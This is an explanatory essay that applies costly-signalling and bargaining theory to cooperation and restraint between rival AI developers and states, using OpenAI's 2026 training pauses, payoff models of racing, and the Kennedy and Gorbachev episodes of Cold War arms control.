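# Costly and verifiable signals of cooperation between AI developers and states

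## What must AI rivals know about each other, and why are promises not enough?

Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence also share some of its dangers, including AI-driven cyberattacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Many of them say they would slow down or accept limits if their rivals did the same. Costly signals of cooperation are actions that make such statements more credible, because a party that planned to exploit its rival would lose too much by taking them. A signal is verifiable if the rival can check that the action took place. The theory behind both ideas comes from the study of war and arms control, where scholars wanted to explain how states that would all be better off at peace misjudge one another. Researchers now apply it to AI, where the parties include companies as well as states.

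In August 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited a recent security incident and signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, and wrote that tighter security had already brought great cost and delay. An official in Beijing who had to advise on this announcement could interpret it in at least three ways. OpenAI may prefer losing time to running a risk, and would welcome a rival that did the same. The run may have hit technical trouble, which the company then presented as caution. Or the company may be using the pause to gather more compute (the hardware and operations that go into training and running models) and will come back faster. A company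 in any of these positions could have published the same text. Such news does reach China. When OpenAI paused training again in late September, 吴汉婴 (Wu Hanying, 2026), a reporter for the state broadcaster, described it within two days as the second pause in three months, in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*.

### Who is sending the message

OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its home government is the United States, while Chinese developers have theirs in Beijing, and these companies and governments can compete in several combinations. In the role-played exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), companies raced each other, sometimes with state backing, and states also raced each other directly. The purely commercial races arose especially where governments let developers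 act as they chose and ignored the risks.

A company's intentions therefore need not match those of its state. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2023 brief on signalling in AI that private firms lead much of the innovation and that their incentives may differ from those of the country where they are based. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which Amodei said would require cooperation with China. A Chinese official would have been badly wrong to read it as American policy, because that same month President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

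The essay also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which affected how it was received. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed it as a plan for containment. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the analyst Lizzi Lee said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that is also cutting off its access to compute.

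So the official should first ask who gave something up by delaying. OpenAI did, but Washington neither ordered the pause nor gave anything up for it, and it might yet press the company to resume. The pause therefore provides hardly any evidence about the United States, though it may provide some about OpenAI.

### Intentions, staying power and compliance

Even after identifying the right sender, the official needs to know three separate things: what the sender intends now, whether it will still hold back later when its circumstances have changed, and whether it is doing what it says.

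Signalling addresses the question about present intentions. A signal is any act by which a sender tries to change what a receiver believes about the sender. In the simplest version, the sender is either a cooperator, who would return the receiver's cooperation, or an exploiter, who would take advantage of it. Much of the literature on signals deals with threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight. The AI case mostly calls for reassurance, where a sender tries to show that it will not exploit the other side's restraint.

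Whether restraint will last is a matter of commitment. A promise may fail to persuade even when the receiver knows it is sincere, because the sender may later have both the power and the motive to break it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which much of this field builds on, isolates the problem by assuming that states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. Bargains can still collapse, because no higher authority will hold a state to its word once it would gain by breaking it. Powell (2006) distinguishes these commitment problems from informational problems, which arise when the parties hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. Better information solves an informational problem but can leave a commitment problem unchanged. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model within weeks of the August announcement (Fortune,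 2026). That broke no promise, but it shows that a statement about the present may cover only a short period.

Compliance has to be verified, which means gathering evidence that a party is doing what it agreed to do, usually by making violations likely to be detected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement, which changes what a party gains or loses by breaking its obligations.

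Evidence on one of these questions can leave the others open. An inspector might establish that a cluster of chips is idle without learning why, and an exploiter may comply fully with an agreement for as long as that suits it. A government might trust a rival's leaders completely and still want inspections, because those leaders do not control every laboratory or cannot bind their successors. Some statements give a rival nothing to inspect. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company can observe.

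### Why a sincere promise sounds like an insincere one

Fearon explains why a state cannot learn a rival's intentions by asking. In his example, one state is deciding how much disputed territory to seize and does not know how willing the other is to fight. The other can announce anything beforehand at no cost. If a fierce announcement led the first state to take less, every opponent would have an incentive to make one, even if it were unwilling to fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and acts as it would have without one. Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk.

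Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A false reassurance from the same crisis is closer to the AI problem. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. This may have made the British foreign secretary slow to see that a sterner warning was necessary.

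An exploiter in AI has the same incentive as Bethmann. It gains most when its rival slows down, so it has every reason to profess caution. Suppose the official in Beijing initially thinks the other side is equally likely to be a cooperator or an exploiter. If both types would certainly promise restraint, hearing the promise leaves those odds unchanged. Silence can be just as hard to interpret. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so far only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This may mean that China is not racing, but if it were racing and preferred not to advertise it, its officials' statements would look much the same.

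Fearon allows that costless statements can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and that parties who deal with each other repeatedly in similar circumstances may build reputations worth protecting. But a handful of governments negotiating over a technology that changes every few months are not obviously in that position.

### Two games that look alike

How much the official would gain from reading the rival's mind depends on what each side wants, as two small games show. In both, states A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

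The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

The two games differ only in the value of racing alone, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B restrains, and 0 rather than −3 if B races. Proof that B will restrain therefore doesn't change A's choice, and only shows A that it can exploit B. In the assurance game, the same proof would lead A to restrain, because A would get 2 by restraining and 0 by racing. A would race only if it feared that B would.

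Information about intentions can therefore produce cooperation in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty. Suppose a state caught racing while its rival restrains faces a sanction that lowers its payoff by 4, and the chance of catching it is one half. The expected penalty is 2, so racing alone is now worth 1 instead of 3, and a state does better to restrain if its rival does too. The penalty only works with both verification, to detect racing, and enforcement, to impose the sanction.

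A real receiver may not know which payoff table applies. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which cooperators have assurance-game preferences, exploiters have prisoner's-dilemma preferences, and each player knows only its own type. Trust, in this model, is the probability that the other player is a cooperator. In the paper's numbers, a cooperator that has decided to race out of fear scores 1 if its rival restrains and 0 if the rival races. So even a frightened cooperator would like its rival to believe a promise of restraint that the cooperator does not mean to keep.

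### How much trust is enough

Let *g* be what a cooperator gains by restraining instead of racing when its rival restrains, and *l* what it loses by restraining instead of racing when its rival races. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is a cooperator, and assume for now that a cooperator will restrain. Compared with racing, restraint brings *g* with probability *p* and costs *l* with probability 1 − *p*. It is the better choice when

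*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* > 0, that is, when *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. In the assurance game above, *g* is 2 and *l* is 3, so the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. The official who gives even odds, or 0.5, is below the threshold and should advise racing. If the rival is actually a cooperator making the same calculation, both sides race and get 0 instead of 2. In Yoder and Haynes's version, *g* and *l* are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

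Offensive realists in international relations hold that states must act on worst-case assumptions about each other, which amounts to treating *p* as zero whatever the evidence. By the formula, that is sensible only if *l* is very large relative to *g*. A good signal raises *p*, and verification can lower the threshold that *p* must reach. If early warning of a breach let A resume before it had lost much, so that *l* fell from 3 to 1, the threshold would drop from 0.6 to about 0.33. Adding the sanction makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but *g* there is only 1, so A would still need to be 75 per cent sure that B will restrain.

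The main dispute is over the values of *g* and *l*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma under the racers' own assumptions. If the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer joint restraint to racing. The argument is persuasive for leaders who accept its premises, but a leader who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News quoted Trump, may see a game in which the best outcome is to race while the rival holds back.

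Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. They cut the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But *g* is now zero, so the trust threshold is 1, and a state would have to be certain of its rival's restraint for restraint to be as good as racing. Their case therefore needs their further claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own, for instance through joint work on safety techniques.

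*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their best choices depend on how bad they think a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain the technology remains. These factors produce four "worlds". The signs of *g* (what a state gains by joining a pause) and *l* (what it loses by pausing while its rival races) help to tell them apart. In Safe Harmony, both states would pause even against a racing rival (*l* is negative), so they need no trust. In Preemption, neither gains by joining a pause (*g* is negative), so reassurance would not change what they do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Signals of intention decide the outcome only in Trust, where *g* and *l*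 are both positive, because each state would pause if it expected its rival to pause and race if it expected its rival to race.

Two features of this model matter for the official in Beijing. Preemption is most likely when the rivals are nearly level, and ABC News noted that, by some measures, Chinese AI models are already as capable as American ones. The model also depends on perceived costs, so one side may exploit the other without malice, only because it thinks a loss of control is unlikely or would not be so bad. A signal of good intentions would then have to convey how the sender views the technology as well as the rival.

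Nor can the official assume that a cooperator will hold back, because a cooperator that doubts its rival will race. If the official puts the chance that Washington is a cooperator at 0.8, and the chance that a cooperative Washington trusts Beijing enough to hold back at 0.7, the chance of restraint is 0.56, just under the threshold of 0.6. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can escape this position by sending costly signals, provided that they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

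## When does a costly act reveal its sender's intentions?

Kydd's condition for reassurance belongs to a line of reasoning that began in labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify the more productive applicants before hiring them. The employer cannot see productivity, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. Applicants cannot change some of the traits an employer can see, such as age. Spence used "signal" only for visible traits that applicants can change at a cost, such as education.

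In Spence's example, applicants from one group are worth 1 to the employer and applicants from the other are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Education has no effect on productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the standard leaves a less productive applicant with 2 − *y*, which is less than the lower wage if *y* is above 1. It leaves a more productive applicant with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than the lower wage if *y* is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people hired confirms the rule. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike and the receiver learns nothing.

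The sorting depends on the difference between the two groups' costs. If education cost both groups the same, either everyone would get it or no one would, however high the cost. Spence calls it a "critical" assumption that more productive people face lower costs, and treats it as a precondition for any lasting signal.

Two other features of the example matter for AI. An education standard of 1.1 or 1.9 would separate the two groups, so how much education counts as proof depends partly on what the employer has come to expect. Signalling can also be wasteful. Without it, the employer would pay everyone a wage equal to the average productivity, and if the less productive group made up under half of the applicants, even the more productive applicants would be better off.

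### The separating condition

The same reasoning applies to a sender that wants a rival's trust. An act distinguishes cooperators from exploiters if it costs cooperators less than the trust is worth to them and costs exploiters more than the trust is worth to them. If the first condition fails, cooperators will not perform the act, and if the second fails, exploiters will copy it.

In an example with invented numbers, the official in Beijing puts the probability that an American developer is a cooperator at 0.4, and would need 0.6 to recommend restraint. The developer announces a delay to a training run. Winning Beijing's trust is worth 3 to either type, since Chinese developers would then slow down too. A cooperator that delays loses 2 in revenue and market position. An exploiter loses the same 2 and also gives up a chance to pull ahead, which it values at another 2.

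| | Cooperator | Exploiter | Exploiter that secretly keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the official's trust | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of the delay | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Net gain from announcing it | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |

If secret work is impossible, only the cooperator delays. An official who sees the delay can therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the sender is a cooperator from 0.4 to 1.

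If the delay instead costs both types 2.9, a cooperator gives up far more than before, but the delay doesn't distinguish the two, because an exploiter would also accept a cost of 2.9 to gain 3. The official needs to know how much more an exploiter would have had to give up, whereas news reports tend to focus on how much the company gave up.

An exploiter may also have more to gain from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI will give it overwhelming military superiority, and who might attack to prevent this. Successful reassurance would spare any American government such an attack, but it would also give an aggressive government the chance to dominate its rivals later. An aggressive government therefore has more to gain from seeming restrained than a restrained one does. In the example,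 an exploiter that valued trust at 5 would accept a cost of 4 and copy the delay.

A longer delay might separate the two types again. If costs rise in proportion to length, a delay 1.4 times as long costs a cooperator 2.8 and an exploiter 5.6, so only the cooperator would find it worthwhile. But if trust is worth 6 to the exploiter, no delay can separate them, because any delay long enough to deter the exploiter would cost the cooperator at least 3, which is all the cooperator stands to gain.

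The official has some control over the size of the reward. With the costs in the table, a reward worth between 2 and 4 separates the types, while a larger one attracts exploiters. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows in a formal model that the more readily a receiver returns cooperation, the more reason hostile senders have to cooperate for now, and the less their behaviour reveals. A less responsive receiver learns more but forgoes the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states. A government that mainly wants everyone to slow down this year might reasonably accept that hostile senders will imitate cooperative ones, but one deciding whether to lower its guard for a decade should be more sparing with its rewards.

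### What happens when exploiters can fake the act

The last column of the table describes an exploiter that announces a delay but carries on in secret. It loses some revenue and must pay for concealment, but it keeps most of its progress, so its cost falls to 1.5 and copying the signal becomes worthwhile. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

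Because exploiters who can hide their work can fake a delay, the signal is weaker, and scepticism alone would drive out cooperators first. A cooperator gives up 2 by delaying, while an exploiter who can hide its work gives up only 1.5. If the official becomes more sceptical, so that a delay wins trust only six times in ten, the expected benefit of delaying drops from 3 to 1.8. Cooperators would then stop delaying, since 1.8 is less than 2, but these exploiters would continue.

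In practice some exploiters could hide a training run and others could not. Let *q* be the proportion that can, and assume that every cooperator delays. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer which has announced a delay is a cooperator is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*).

If a quarter of exploiters copy the delay, the official's estimate rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. The official is still unsure, but the estimate is above the threshold of 0.6. If half of them copy it, the estimate is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so the delay has raised it by 17 percentage points without changing the advice. The estimate equals the threshold when four-ninths of exploiters, or about 44 per cent, copy the delay. If more than that do, a delay no longer raises the estimate enough to change the advice, and a cooperator that understands this has no reason to delay.

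Verification can again deter copying. If an inspector has probability *d* of discovering secret work before the official decides, and an exploiter that is caught loses only the reward, faking brings an expected 3(1 − *d*) − 1.5, which is negative once *d* exceeds one half. If exposure also carries a penalty of 1.5, faking breaks even when *d* is one third. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still deter faking, but they must avoid too many false alarms, because a cooperator that expected a false accusation more than a third of the time would not delay at all.

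An announced delay often needs verification to work as a signal, because how much an exploiter loses depends on whether it actually has to stop. The official might not doubt the revenue OpenAI lost during its August pause, yet still learn little about the company's intentions without a way to check what its computers were doing.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) brought this reasoning into the study of diplomacy and distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending resources immediately, for instance on mobilising troops. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) observed that these costs differ in both timing and conditionality. A tied-hands cost arises later and only if the sender breaks its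 word, while a sunk cost arises immediately, whatever the sender does afterwards. The other two combinations of timing and conditionality give what Quek called installment costs and reducible costs. CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* applied all four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender bears it | Effect of keeping one's word | CSET's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The cost never arises | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
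| Sunk | At once | None | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, at one time or over a period | None | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defines all costly signals as words or deeds for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but the sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its promise. None of the four kinds automatically satisfies the separating condition, and CSET's examples vary considerably in how well they would distinguish a cooperator from an exploiter.

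A developer that publicly promises to test its models ties its hands only if somebody would notice a breach and penalise it. Such a signal is attractive because an honest developer never incurs the penalty. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that leaders do bluff in real crises and left the discrepancy as a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) partly explains it. Mobilising an army sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the sender's chances in a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing can be rational.

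Governments may not tie their hands at all. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from the crises of the Cold War that they avoid binding commitments, which could drag them into the wrong war. Reiter is concerned with threats to fight, but a promise to stop training models has a similar drawback. An irrevocable promise would bind a government even if its rival raced ahead, so the government would probably insist on an escape clause, and every escape clause makes the promise easier for an exploiter to copy.

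Testing facilities are a weak signal of restraint for a different reason. The developer can't recover the money whatever it does next, so the expense doesn't change its later incentives. The spending can inform a rival only if developers that intend to cooperate are more willing to pay for testing than those that intend to race, and a racing developer also wants to know whether its models work. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive state heading for overwhelming superiority would always pay the same sunk costs as a cooperative one, and that installment costs have much the same weakness.

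Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it each year adds installments. A receiver has reason to discount the installments, partly because they lie in the future and partly because the sender may stop paying. Keeping records of AI chips also has recurring clerical costs, but these are about the same for every developer and so don't help a receiver tell developers' intentions apart. However, a developer with a secret training run would also have to falsify its records or leave some chips out of them. If that is difficult, the records are informative about the developer's intentions.

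Reducible costs work best when the sender's later conduct determines whether it gets its money back. Quek gives the example of a government that builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it fights but are largely wasted if it was bluffing. CSET gives the similar example of investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. A developer that intends to show regulators and customers how its models reach their results can recover part of that investment, and more of it than a developer that intends to hide what its models can do, though the latter might still find interpretability useful for engineering.

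Patell and Guest propose a more direct version, in which a state places assets in escrow, recovers them if it honours its commitment and forfeits them if it does not. In the earlier example, an exploiter that fakes a delay gains a net 1.5. If a breach always led to forfeiture, a deposit of 2 would turn this into a loss of 0.5, while an honest developer would get its deposit back. Patell and Guest regard reducible costs as among the more promising options, but point out that governments have little experience of using them for restraint and that the deposit might have to be enormous. Escrow also depends on verification, because somebody would have to establish that a breach had taken place. In Quek's survey experiments, which concerned threats of war, reducible costs were the only kind that made a signal more believable even when small.

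Most real acts combine several kinds of cost, as Quek stresses. When a developer halts a training run, the revenue it has already lost is a sunk cost, and each further week adds an installment cost. If it has publicly named a condition for resuming, it has also tied its hands, to the extent that outsiders can tell whether the condition has been met. Someone assessing the pause can estimate separately how much higher each of these costs would have been for an exploiter.

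### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Fearon, Slantchev and Quek focused mainly on threats. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that credible signals are harder to send when the aim is to reassure.

A state that really will fight can prove it without losing much. It can stake its reputation on standing firm, and its reputation won't suffer because it won't back down. It also recovers part of the money it spends on troops, since they are useful in the war it is prepared to fight. A bluffer that backs down damages its reputation and gets no such use from its troops.

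Reassuring a rival usually requires a sacrifice, even from an honest sender. A state that cuts its forces or turns down an easy gain becomes weaker relative to its rival and to other states. This hurts even a state with no aggressive aims, because it still has to defend itself. An American AI developer that delayed a model to reassure a Chinese rival would face a similar commercial problem, since it would fall behind its American competitors too.

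Tying hands also helps less here. Voters may punish a leader who threatens an adversary and then backs down, but hawkish voters have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise of restraint. Yoder notes that allies might punish the leader, but only if they object to the reversal, matter enough to the sender and could credibly threaten to leave. An American president who promised Beijing a slowdown in AI and then broke the promise would probably face some criticism at home, but might also win praise for refusing to let China catch up.

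Signals tend to reveal little when honest senders give up nothing to send them. Yoder's example is investment in defensive weapons. If these are cheaper than offensive weapons and easy to tell apart from them, a peaceful state loses nothing by buying only defensive weapons, but many hostile states would do the same. Better protection against the theft of AI models is plausibly similar, because both cautious developers and developers that intend to win a race want it.

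Yoder adds that it can be unclear which issue a signal refers to. States making threats have reason to be honest about which issues they care about most, because they want concessions on those. A hostile state trying to reassure others wants to obscure them. Nazi Germany, for example, presented its expansion in the 1930s as a limited effort to reunite Germans. Sincere acts can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's August pause might show that the company takes its models' hacking abilities seriously, but reveal almost nothing about whether it would give up a commercial or military lead.

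When a signal burdens honest senders, some of them will decide not to send it, which makes it weaker evidence of cooperation. In the example, a delay raised the official's estimate to 0.73 when every cooperator delayed and a quarter of exploiters copied them. If only half of the cooperators can manage a delay and the same number of exploiters copy them, the estimate falls to 0.2/0.35, or 0.57, which is below the threshold. It falls because exploiters now make up a larger share of those who delay. Rosenstock describes a similar problem for AI companies, which can send undemanding signals without changing their behaviour much, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with staying competitive.

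Yoder's argument leaves room for reassurance, including through signals designed to harm honest senders less. For instance, if several competing developers delayed together, each would lose less of its market position, while an exploiter would still give up its chance to move ahead.

### Large enough to persuade, small enough to risk

Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes summarise their position, argue that a state that distrusts its rival will find any persuasive signal too dangerous to send, because the rival could exploit the weakness it creates. Where exploitation is difficult, the signal is safe to send, but hostile states can then send it too. Critics of reassurance call this the Goldilocks problem, and they doubt that a signal can ever be both persuasive and safe enough to send.

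Kydd replies that the sender can choose the size of the first step. In Kydd's model, two players interact over two rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to restrain or race, and each sees the other's first choice before making the second. The stakes may be much smaller in the first round than in the second. Let *s* be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's, so that an *s* of 0.25 means the first round is a quarter as important. Let *p*, as before, be the probability each player assigns to the other being a cooperator.

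Yoder and Haynes set the payoffs so that both types get 0 if both players race and −1 if they restrain alone. A cooperator gets 2 from joint restraint and 1 from racing alone, and an exploiter gets 1 from joint restraint and 2 from racing alone. When *p* is below one half, the trust threshold in this version of the game, these payoffs determine the size of a suitable first step.

An exploiter that restrains in the first round to look trustworthy gives up *s* whichever type it faces, since it gets *s* instead of 2*s* against a cooperator and −*s* instead of 0 against another exploiter. In return, it has a probability *p* of facing a cooperator that it has now fooled and can exploit for 2 in the second round. Its expected gain is therefore 2*p*, so restraining leaves it worse off if *s* is greater than 2*p*.

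A cooperator that restrains in the first round also runs a risk, but a smaller one. It loses *s* if it faces an exploiter and gains *s* if it faces another cooperator, so its expected cost is *s*(1 − 2*p*). The benefit is again 2*p*, this time from joint restraint in the second round. The two types therefore separate when

2*p* < *s* < 2*p* / (1 − 2*p*).

This is the separating condition again, with the same prize for both types and a lower cost for the cooperator. The right-hand side is always larger than the left, so a suitable first step exists for any nonzero *p*, however small.

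| Initial trust (*p*) | Size of first step that separates the types (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 to 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

Even cooperators will not take a first step larger than this, and exploiters will sometimes copy a smaller one. Rivals with little trust in each other should therefore start with something minor and move to more important matters only after both have passed the first test. Two governments that could not risk halting their most advanced training runs might begin with a brief joint delay of a less important one.

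The result undermines the claim that rational states can never reassure each other, though the table also partly supports the realists. At an initial trust of 0.1, the first step has to be worth between a fifth and a quarter of the second, and neither government would know the payoffs or the other's beliefs precisely enough to target so narrow a range. They could easily choose a first step that proved nothing, or propose one that neither dared to take.

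Whether a suitable first step is guaranteed to exist also depends on how much the exploiter stands to gain. If racing alone gives it 3 instead of 2 and nothing else changes, then at a trust of 0.1 only a first step larger than about 0.27 deters imitation. Cooperators still refuse anything above 0.25, so no first step fully separates the types. At a trust of 0.4, the range of steps that do separate them hardly changes, running from about 0.86 to 4. Small steps are therefore least dependable when rivals start with deep distrust and believe that getting ahead in AI will bring large gains. Even with the original payoffs, laboratory players reassured each other less often than the model predicts, and Yoder and Haynes found that low initial trust made reassurance even harder.

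## Have costly gestures built trust between rivals before?

The idea of starting with small steps is older than Kydd's model. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed that the United States ease the Cold War through a series of unilateral steps, a strategy he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state following it announces a conciliatory step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind, without making the step depend on a response. It chooses steps that the rival can check, keeps enough weapons to retaliate, and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, the United States could take a bigger step after a comparable response, and if none came it could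 reverse its steps without major harm to its security.

A step that is easy to reverse is usually easy for an exploiter to take, so one step should barely change the receiver's estimate of the sender. GRIT therefore relies on repetition. Suppose 90% of cooperators and 70% of exploiters would take a given small step. A receiver starts, like the official in Beijing, with a 0.4 probability that the sender is a cooperator. One step raises that only to 0.46. If each further step is an independent test, three steps raise it to 0.59 and four to 0.65, which is above the 0.6 threshold. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because an exploiter that had planned the whole series as a deception would take the fourth step as readily as the first.

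### Kennedy's test suspension, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, halted the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Belfer Center says that Kennedy's halt led directly to the treaty. It also lists reciprocal cuts in the production of fissile material for weapons, in defence budgets and in front-line troops in Central Europe.

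Kennedy gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and it kept testing underground. A president who wanted a nuclear advantage could have made the same announcement. He took a greater political risk, because the Soviet Union had abruptly ended an earlier informal moratorium in 1961 and a second such surprise would have made him look naive. But he would have faced that embarrassment only if Moscow had resumed testing, and an insincere president would have faced it too.

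Even so, Khrushchev seems to have taken the speech seriously, and told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. It is harder to show that the speech changed Soviet policy. Moscow rejected a treaty that would have allowed underground tests in August 1962, and Khrushchev accepted one in July 1963. The speech came between those dates, but so did the missile crisis, which frightened both leaders, and an open quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. China was working on its own bomb, so the Soviet Union had a reason to want a test ban whatever it thought of Kennedy. The speech probably helped Khrushchev act on interests he already had.

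The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode as a trial of Osgood's strategy, described many of its gestures as more psychological than strategic. Neither side gave up any future options, and by the autumn the process was stalling, partly because the speed of the thaw alarmed West Germany and some Americans. According to the Belfer Center's account, Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. On either account, the steps were never large enough to test whether one superpower would accept real vulnerability to the other. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force later in the decade.

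### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987–88

Mikhail Gorbachev also suspended nuclear tests in August 1985, a few months after becoming Soviet leader. His suspension covered underground tests as well and lasted about eighteen months, and he allowed American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. He therefore gave up more than Kennedy had, and his suspension was easier to check. The Reagan administration still dismissed it as propaganda, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of tests, and continued its own.

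Gorbachev's later concessions were much larger. On 8 December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. To get the treaty, Gorbachev dropped a demand that Washington first limit its work on missile defence, and agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count. Each side also let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the West to do the same. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and river-crossing units.

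American leaders drew different conclusions from these acts. When asked in Moscow in May 1988 about having called the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan replied that he had been talking about another era. The incoming Bush administration was warier and spent its first months in 1989 reviewing policy. Its national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney publicly predicted that Gorbachev would fail and that a more hostile leader might follow. No signal of Gorbachev's own intentions could have removed this doubt about whether he would last. Most of the remaining sceptics changed their minds only after Moscow allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall at the end of 1989.

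The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline drove Gorbachev's concessions. Soviet growth had slowed sharply, the armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of national output by common Western estimates, and the price of oil, a leading Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. Any Soviet leader would have been under pressure to cut back. If so, the concessions were poor evidence of Gorbachev's intentions, because a hostile leader short of money would have made them too. In the earlier example, where trust was worth 3 and a delay cost an exploiter 4, economic trouble is equivalent to lowering the exploiter's cost below 3.

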